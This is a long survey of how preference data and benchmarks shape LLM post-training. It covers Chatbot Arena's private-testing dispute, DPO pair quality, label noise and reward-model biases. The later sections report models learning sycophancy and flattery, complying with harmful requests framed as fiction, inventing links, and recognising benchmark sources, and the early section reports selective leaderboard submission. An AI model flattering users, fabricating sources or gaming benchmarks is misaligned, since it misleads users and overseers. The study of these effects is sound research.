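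Singh and colleagues first object to private testing, which let companies enter unreleased models under aliases and publish a score only for the one they eventually released. They found 27 private models from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4 came out. When a company tries many versions and keeps the highest scorer, that model's score will be partly due to luck.

To measure the effect, they entered one model twice without telling Arena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

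LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of this. Arena had published its testing policy in March 2024, and any developer could enter several versions if there was capacity. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 was noise. LMArena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank as new votes came in.

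The point about noise is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because noise lets a company gain by picking the best of several tries. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public reply skipped this issue. LMArena addressed it in the longer response: if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

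The two sides also disagree about who receives the data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source ones. LMArena counters that open models account for 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% total for the two open groups in the first estimate.

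Access to these prompts would help a company prepare for later votes. In a sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much Arena data can help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the amount of training the same and changed only the share of examples that came from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own instruction data, which included maths, code and several languages. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's prompts.

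| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge test) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena conversations more than doubled the win rate on prompts of the same kind. Only the data changed, so this is good evidence that the data caused the gain. Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, since MMLU didn't improve. But MMLU measures knowledge, which better chat data might not affect. Testing on conversations from another source, such as WildChat, would have been more informative. If the gains had disappeared there, it would have meant that the model had learned patterns specific to Arena rather than how to chat.

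LMArena objects that the experiment used Arena-Hard and a judge model, so it can't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. This is true, and Singh and colleagues do report the gain as an Arena-Hard result. The experiment shows that companies have a strong reason to train on such data, but not how many do.

Private testing could influence data even if no Arena conversation enters the training set. Late in development, a company usually has several candidate models, which may differ in their post-training recipes. If it releases the one that does best in Arena, it is also using Arena votes to choose a recipe.

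### Who still uses AlpacaEval?

AlpacaEval is still common in papers that propose new training methods, which often test them on models of around 8 billion parameters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) calls the combination of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard a de facto standard. AlpacaEval 2 also appeared in *SP^2DPO* (January 2026), *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (February 2026) and *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (July 2026). These examples show that the test is still in use, but not what share of all papers report it.

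The scores often aren't comparable, because researchers change the test:

- *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) uses the original version, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.
- *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses only the first 200 prompts to save money, and these may not represent all five sources equally.
- *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces the judge with GPT-4.1.

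Ettinger and colleagues also switched to GPT-4.1 for Olmo 3, expecting it to be more reliable. The switch cut the cost of running the test by about 90%.

Changing the judge can greatly affect scores. *LSC-DPO* (2026), from October, reports that OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 Turbo version that judged earlier Arena-Hard results. The researchers therefore retested eight preference-trained models from the SimPO study with GPT-4.1. All eight did worse than the instruction-tuned model they had started from, which scored 26.4%, compared with 20.1% for SimPO and 16.3% for DPO. On a newer, harder set of prompts, the starting model scored 9.2%, while SimPO and DPO scored about 2%.

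On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, by contrast, preference training had seemed to help. The researchers caution that results from the new judge may not be comparable with the old ones, and they kept Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation. AlpacaEval 2's standard judge is the same retired model, so its older results will also be hard to reproduce exactly. Some of the gains on these tests may reflect only a better match to the preferences of one version of GPT-4.

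### What is replacing it, and are the data changing?

No single test has taken AlpacaEval's place. Ettinger and colleagues complain that few evaluations reliably measure how well a model chats with users. In their comparison of data mixes, AlpacaEval was the only measure of open-ended conversation; the other eight tests covered knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and precise instruction-following. A builder who follows the average of such a suite has more reason to add maths and code than conversation, so broader test suites can push data away from generic tasks.

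*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* also tests models on sets of 400 and 800 prompts from HelpSteer3. Testing on prompts from a preference dataset is convenient, but it can't show which tasks the dataset lacks.

The largest developers have moved much further. In a November 2026 talk, Lambert described reinforcement learning as the centrepiece of post-training since 2025. The talk includes a breakdown of one day's training at Microsoft AI into eight kinds of problem. A typical attempt took from 2 minutes for instruction-following to 93 minutes for software engineering. The list includes tool use, web research and web development, but open-ended conversation has no category of its own. These developers are clearly building data for other tasks, probably less because benchmarks changed than because customers pay for working software and a program can often check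 whether it works.

Reward models have their own benchmarks. RewardBench, released in March 2024, tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers to a prompt higher. The prompts cover coding and safety as well as chat, so a high score requires training on preference pairs from more than everyday conversation. RewardBench 2 followed in June 2025.

Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, which recombine older preference sets, both appeared within a year of RewardBench, so the benchmark may have had some influence on the data. But reward models had also become more widely used by then, and that alone would have created demand for better preference pairs.

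A good RewardBench score may not lead to a better chatbot either. Lambert calls the benchmark "a proxy for a proxy" because it measures how well a reward model predicts preferences, which is only a stand-in for how good a language model trained with that reward model will be. A builder who selects pairs for their effect on RewardBench still has to train a language model on them to find out whether they help.

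## What makes a preference pair useful for training?

Since 2025, several teams have directly tested what makes a preference pair useful by training copies of one model on different pairs and comparing the results. They broadly agree that the chosen answer should be reliably better than the rejected one and not much worse than what the model can already write. They disagree about how much improving the chosen answer further helps.

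### How much does the quality of the chosen answer matter?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to sort the answers into five quality levels. They then trained copies of the checkpoint with DPO, varying only the quality levels that the chosen and rejected answers came from.

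| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 | 76.8 | 62.1 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 62.1 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 63.3 |
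| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 62.5 |

Raising the chosen answer from low quality to the best available added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the rejected answer was always the worst. When the chosen answer was always the best, replacing the worst rejected answer with a high-quality one lowered the score by only 2.9 points. Maths and knowledge scores varied by only two or three points across all seven mixes. The effect is therefore mostly on AlpacaEval, whose judge may score style in a similar way to the reward model that sorted the answers.

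A better chosen answer also widens the gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effects. When they held the gap almost constant, better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the chosen answers fixed and making the rejected ones worse added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, even though the gap nearly doubled in one comparison and more than tripled in the other. They conclude that DPO works mainly by teaching the model what a good answer looks like, and call it "intuitively unreasonable" to expect a model to end up much better than its chosen answers.

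### Can weak answers improve a stronger model?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports such an improvement. Its simplest experiment counts bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally writes about six per answer, and training it to imitate answers with three lowered that to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the count to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the count to 1.1, while pairs in which both answers had three headings hardly changed the model's usual count.

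They then tried the idea on the same Tülu model that Pan and colleagues used. They kept the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data but discarded the answers and GPT-4o's judgments. One small model wrote every chosen answer and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer, and nobody checked which answer was better. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu model's average | Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 |
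|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | Several, mostly stronger | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The best of these cheap sets did as well as Tülu 3's own data, for which GPT-4o's judgments alone cost about $10,000.

The chosen answers may not have been "weak" in every subject, though. Qwen 2.5 3B only matched the Tülu model on average, but it scored twice as high on competition maths (63.1 against 31.2), so some of the gain may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The 1.5B model gives clearer evidence because it was over 11 points worse than the Tülu model on average and almost ten points worse on GSM8K. Training with its answers as the chosen ones still raised the Tülu model's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 79.8.

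To measure the effect of the gap, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu model got worse when trained on either of two datasets in which the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and the 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that when both answers are far better than the trained model's own, training against the rejected one also suppresses good behaviour.

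### Do the two findings conflict?

They conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues derive a formula for the model that perfectly minimises the DPO loss, assuming that each prompt's chosen and rejected answers are independent of each other:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the probability that answer $y$ appears as the chosen answer to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l$ is the probability that it appears as the rejected one. As before, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

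Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the model is correct 60% of the time before training, the chosen answers 40%, and the rejected answers 20%. Correct answers get a weight of 0.6 × (0.4/0.2) = 1.2 and wrong ones 0.4 × (0.6/0.8) = 0.3, so the trained model would be correct 1.2/1.5 = 80% of the time, twice as often as the chosen answers. The improvement depends on how much more often correct answers appear among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones.

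But if the model itself writes the rejected answers, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the trained model ends up exactly as good as the chosen answers, so their quality is a ceiling. Pan and colleagues tested a version of this by having the model write new rejected answers throughout training while keeping the best answers as the chosen ones. The model scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, little better than the 35.8 from simply imitating the chosen answers.

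In practice, training produces much smaller gains than the formula predicts. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, its average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3.

The two teams still disagree about whether it helps to make chosen answers better than the trained model's own. Geng and colleagues found that this added little, while Pan and colleagues found steady gains. Perhaps many of the lower-quality chosen answers in Pan's study came from UltraFeedback's weaker 2023 models and were still below the trained model's level, which could explain the gains. In both studies, AlpacaEval scores changed much more than scores on the other benchmarks, so a developer who cares about open-ended chat probably has more reason to pay for excellent chosen answers than one who cares about maths.

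### Olmo 3 and the risk of using only two models

Ettinger and colleagues relied on the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers when they trained Olmo 3's reasoning model. Training it further to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but the same answers helped when each was paired with a much weaker rejected answer. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more after this stage than directly after instruction tuning. Because the chosen answers came from a strong model, Olmo 3 supports the value of a gap but provides little evidence about weak chosen answers.

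Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had much less success with pairs of this kind. They took a preference set for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, in which a judge model had compared answers from many models, and replaced the chosen answers with ones from Qwen3 4B and the rejected answers with ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Across six trained models, the original set raised benchmark scores by an average of 2.2 points, while the new pairs lowered them by 0.4. Answers from other pairs of models mostly produced small average gains, but the original set did better for every model they tested.

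Their explanation is that when one model writes every chosen answer, its habits give the label away. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen answers with some habit, such as bold text, and $p_r$ the share of rejected answers with it. A rule that looks only at the habit, and guesses when both answers or neither have it, picks the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, and a stylistic habit appears in 80% of the first model's responses and 30% of the second's. A rule that picks the response with the habit, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right 75% of the time without considering content. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make the habit less predictive. Using many models, each of which can write either the preferred or the rejected response, partly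 cancels out their habits.

Two results support this account. During training, models learned to rank the single-pair data about 27 percentage points more accurately than the judged data, but they didn't improve on benchmarks. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, three of four trained models did better than they had with single pairs, but worse than with the judged data.

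It is unclear why Geng and colleagues did so well with a single pair. Their recipe also raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 it reached with its own judged data. Geng and colleagues trained larger models on average and used different tests. Single-pair data was also very sensitive to the learning rate, and the first runs by Curci and colleagues didn't include the lower rates they added later. For now, a mixture looks safer than either kind of pair alone. The Olmo 3 team used both kinds in its set for ordinary chat models and found them complementary.

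It is also uncertain which differences between two answers a model learns from. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) sampled answers to 3,500 maths problems from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter one, trying every combination of right and wrong final answers. The trained model's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when both answers were wrong or when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. A correct final answer evidently isn't the main source of the gain. However, the gains are so small that the extra training itself may account for some of them.

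### Does the trained model need to write the answers?

Developers prefer on-policy answers because each model has its own writing patterns, and a comparison between two answers the model could plausibly give should be more relevant to its later behavior. But Lambert notes that the need for such data isn't well documented, and that the case for it rests partly on reports from companies that collected it in several rounds.

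In a more controlled test, Pan and colleagues replaced some of the ready-made rejected answers with answers from the model being trained (on-policy data). When the chosen answers were good, a 10% share of on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. A 20% share did no better. When the chosen answers were poor, the AlpacaEval gain was only about two points.

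On-policy answers therefore seem to improve good data but not to compensate for bad data. They also aren't essential, since every answer in the cheap Qwen sets came from a model other than the one being trained. A developer with a downloaded dataset could keep its chosen answers and generate a small share of the rejected ones with their own model, which costs far less than collecting a new dataset.

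### How far does majority voting reduce label noise?

Annotators sometimes pick the worse answer because they hurry, misread the prompt or lack the knowledge to judge. The usual remedy is to ask several people and take the majority. If each is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

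With $p$ = 0.75, this gives 0.42 + 0.42 ≈ 0.84. The figure rises to 90% with five annotators and 93% with seven, so each extra pair of votes adds less than the last.

Agreement rates give a rough estimate of $p$, the probability that an annotator labels a pair correctly. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which fits a $p$ of about 0.84, and a majority of three would then be right 93% of the time. This estimate assumes that every pair has a right answer. If people want different things from a reply, their disagreement isn't error, and a majority vote only shows which preference is more common.

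The weaker assumption is that annotators make errors independently. Suppose a fifth of the pairs contain a confident, well-written mistake, and each annotator is right on only 25% of those pairs but on 87.5% of the rest. Average accuracy is still 75%, but a majority vote of three annotators is right on only 80% of all pairs. Adding more annotators barely raises this figure, because it makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the pairs that contain the mistake.

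Labeling a pair more than once also leaves fewer judgments for new pairs. With 30,000 judgments, a developer could label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. If each judgment is 75% accurate, single labels give 22,500 right and 7,500 wrong, a surplus of 15,000 right labels. Taking the majority of three judgments gives about 8,400 right and 1,600 wrong, a surplus of about 6,900. If wrong labels cancel right ones, single labels are better for training. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where every error distorts the score, or when good prompts are scarce.

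Random noise in the labels may do little harm. GPT-4o's labels matched those based on model size on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, and when Geng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels instead, the model's average score fell from 63.4 to 62.9. The errors that Curci and colleagues warn about, however, are all in the same direction, so a large dataset doesn't average them out.

Developers can also build some pairs that can be labeled without a vote. Lambert describes asking a model for the same thing with and without a condition, such as a cake recipe without nuts and an ordinary cake recipe. Both recipes are then paired as answers to the nut-free request, with the first labeled as chosen and the second as rejected. The label could be wrong, for instance if the ordinary recipe also contains no nuts, but an automatic check can catch many such cases.

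### How people and models cleaned 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face. They called the pool SynPref-40M and cleaned it in two stages.

In the first stage, language models described what type of task each pair involved, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge that pair. Annotators checked these descriptions and labeled a small share of the pairs. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.

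The team then trained a reward model on machine-labeled pairs and tested it against the human labels. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the system retrieved eight similar unlabeled pairs. For each pair it got right, the system retrieved fewer as the model's confidence rose, and only one when the model gave the right order a probability of 0.9. A group of language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in their instructions. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

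The second stage was fully automated. The team trained another reward model on only human-verified labels, then used it with the best reward model from the first stage and the language models to check the remaining tens of millions of pairs. In the end, 26 million of the 40 million pairs passed.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in all. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. To find out what this work contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round under different conditions and averaged the resulting reward models' benchmark scores.

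| How people labeled the added pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added pairs | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 |
| With the machine-written descriptions | 72.1 |
| With the descriptions, tools and full instructions | 74.2 |

The first gain is too small to mean much, since similar batches of data produced scores up to 0.6 points apart. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points. People evidently contributed most when they had time, tools and clear criteria.

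The team also measured how often each method's labels matched the team's verified labels. On objective questions, language models alone matched 75% of the time, people without language-model tools 81%, and language models guided by similar human-labeled examples 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The comparison somewhat favours the team's method, because the verified labels came from people who followed the same instructions with the same tools.

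The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. When Liu and colleagues added back discarded pairs with their labels reversed, the average rose to 88.6, so the original labels on many of those pairs were probably wrong.

The higher-scoring reward model also produced a better chatbot. After instruction tuning, a Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised that average to 34.4 with the stronger of two older Skywork reward models and to 40.9 with the new one.

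The pool draws on many sources but is concentrated in a few tasks. Information seeking makes up 40.4% and coding 32.7%, and over 95% of the pairs are in English. Role-play accounts for only 0.37%. If that share holds for the whole pool, it amounts to about 148,000 pairs, far more than the roughly 6,000 role-play pairs in the four general sets that Djuhera and colleagues compared. But language models wrote the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of the pool, so the pool may contain little of what role-play users actually ask for.

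### Do more pairs help?

Extra data was worth adding only after it had been cleaned. On an early version of the pool, adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved scores over the small starting set, while scores kept rising as the team added checked pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of that version, beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which more data kept improving judgments of objective questions but not of subjective ones.

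In 2024, it was hard to say which public datasets were better than others. Shen, Sharma and Qin noted in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that developers often trained reward models on the same few datasets, and that nobody was measuring how the datasets differed. They proposed comparing them by scale (how many comparisons a dataset contains), label noise (how many of its labels are wrong) and information content (how much a model can learn from each pair).

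Liu and colleagues later compared 39 public datasets by training the same kind of reward model on each. Dataset size explained little of the difference in scores. HelpSteer3, with about 40,000 human comparisons, averaged 68.2, and a mixture of 700,000 pairs from eight sources averaged 68.7. The best single set, built for the smallest OLMo 2 model, reached 69.4, while all the sets combined reached 68.9. Differences of half a point may be noise, but pooling everything brought no clear gain.

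A test like this shows which dataset is better but not why, so the three measures are still useful for deciding what to fix. In the Tülu 3 experiments on language models, extra pairs likewise helped only if they added new prompts.

### Which prompts are worth answering?

A model may write two equally good answers to a very easy prompt, or two equally useless answers to one that is far too hard, and neither pair is very useful for training. Difficulty depends on the model and changes during training, so a fixed label of "easy" or "hard" soon becomes outdated.

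The weight DPO gives each pair during training is a better measure of the pair's usefulness. DPO scales its update by the probability that the model still gives to the wrong order. The weight is 0.08 for a pair the model already orders correctly with a probability of 0.92, and 0.5 for a pair it has yet to learn anything about. Some selection methods keep the pairs with the largest gap in reward-model scores, but a large gap is little use if the model has already learned the preference. These methods also have to generate and score answers to every prompt before they can select pairs.

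*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOTA, a method that avoids most of that computation in online training, where the model keeps generating new answers and a reward model keeps labeling them. DOTA uses the current model's probabilities for the two answers in a pair to estimate how strongly the pair would change the model. The exact calculation also requires the reference model, but the two models stay close enough during online training to leave it out. DOTA works in rounds, using these estimates to choose promising prompts before the model has answered them, so the model generates answers for only a small part of the pool.

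This cut computation to about a third for Llama 3 8B and two smaller Qwen3 models on prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraChat, without lowering performance across 13 tasks. Developers who download finished pairs would save less, because other models have already written the answers. A pair can also produce a large update because its label is wrong and the model ranks the two answers correctly, so developers who select pairs this way have more reason to check the labels first.

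## What unwanted behaviour does preference data teach?

Training on preference pairs rewards any feature that is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, whether or not anyone wanted it. Curci and colleagues saw this in pairs written by just two models. Human labels can have the same effect, rewarding features such as length, flattery or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

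### How a slight preference for length grows

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one, and no annotator cares about length. In 50 of the pairs, one answer leaves out something the user needs, and the annotators choose the complete one. Complete answers tend to be longer, so the long answer wins 35 of these pairs. In the other 50, the answers are equally good, the annotators pick at random, and the long answer wins 25. Overall, the long answer wins 60 of the 100 pairs.

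A reward model that recognised completeness perfectly would have no use for length. But length is much easier to detect. Take the extreme case of a reward model that detects only length and gives the longer answer a fixed bonus $b$. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the data:

$$\sigma(b) = 0.6, \quad \text{so} \quad b = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

If a language model writes long answers half the time before it is trained with this reward, the drift penalty determines how much that share grows. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, long answers become $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ times as likely as short ones, so the trained model writes them 98% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, it would write them 60% of the time.

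In practice, training usually stops before reaching this optimum, and reward models respond to more than length. Still, a bias that is hard to see in a sample of pairs can become obvious in the trained model.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a general version of the argument. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. They treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that an answer can express:

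$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training, $\pi^*$ is the ideal trained model, $c_i$ measures how strongly answer $y$ expresses concept $i$, and $K$ depends only on the prompt. The developer wanted some of these concepts, such as honesty, but others are in the sum only because they correlate with the labels.

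Ettinger and colleagues noticed that preference data often promotes wordy answers, so they reduced the length bias in Dolci Instruct DPO before training Olmo 3 on it.

### Which features do reward models overvalue?

Long answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't prove a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both answers in each pair were rewrites. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of three judge models and four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data.

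The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more often than they agreed. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs.

The training data contained smaller imbalances in the same direction. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had, on average, a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a stronger positive correlation with the reward model's (+0.36).

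To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the results. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The benefit was uneven:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
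| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the fix, the reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery less. A developer should therefore find out what people prefer before adding corrected pairs. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained with them would write better answers.

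The judge models picked the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so AI feedback could teach more flattery than human labels do.

### Do human labels reward sycophancy?

Sycophancy means agreeing with users regardless of the truth. A common explanation is that annotators like answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study from Meta, tests this on three sets of human judgments. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each set and kept those in which the user made a claim. A grader model, Gemini 3 Flash, assessed whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also flagged inappropriate agreement, where an answer accepts a claim it should have corrected or qualified. The grader matched the majority of three human raters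 on 92% of 299 test cases.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap for inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The researchers call the preference for agreement weak and say it is often strongest where agreement is right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

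Calling this effect "weak" may understate what a model could learn from it. Pairs in which both answers agree equally teach almost nothing about agreement, because it can't explain why one of them won. Among pairs in which only one answer agreed inappropriately, that answer won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 60% in the length example. How much a reward model would learn to favour inappropriate agreement depends on how else the answers differ, such as one having a friendlier tone.

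These small gaps are also uncertain. Two other grader models found the same overall direction in all three datasets, but the graders often disagreed about individual answers. Of the answers that all three models graded, the main grader flagged 42% for inappropriate agreement and the most lenient flagged 31%. Three of the researchers helped build Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results.

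### From labels to trained models

The Meta researchers trained no model on these labels, so their audit can't show how much sycophancy the labels cause. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out in theory how a reward changes a model. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers to some prompt that agree with a false claim in it. Under light training, $p$ changes by approximately

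$$\Delta p \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\; p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ is the average reward for answers that agree and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ is the average for answers that don't. A reward model can therefore favour agreement with true claims without making the language model more sycophantic, as long as it scores corrections of false claims higher. The risk is that it learns a general liking for agreement from the true claims and applies it to the false ones.

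The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with a false claim. $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time, so the same reward has a thirteenth of the effect on the second model. Under stronger training, average rewards no longer determine whether agreement rises or falls, because a few flattering answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration.

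The Meta study's one training experiment used AI judges instead of the human labels. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The judge's rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, emphasised either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasised the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge.

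The gap went in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen those values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. One rubric, for social harmony, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

Sycophancy can also increase without any further training. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

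### Predicting what a dataset will teach

In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open data to find unwanted behaviour and trace it to training examples. Bhalla and colleagues ran the roughly 260,000 pairs in Dolci through a Llama 3.1 8B model that had finished instruction tuning but not preference training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. For each group of related features, they measured the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected answers, and used it to predict how DPO would change the model.

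They then trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. For features measured across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to one kind of prompt, R² was 0.58. Such prompts often made up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the results are weaker evidence about requests unlike those in the training data.

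The method revealed several behaviours that DPO had strengthened:

| Behaviour | Result of the best fix |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction | More refusals, with most of the benchmark gains kept |
| Inventing links on sensitive topics | Partial but statistically reliable reduction |
| Praising users for nonsensical physics ideas | No statistically reliable reduction |
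| Writing crude fan fiction | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Recognising which benchmark a question came from | No statistically reliable reduction |

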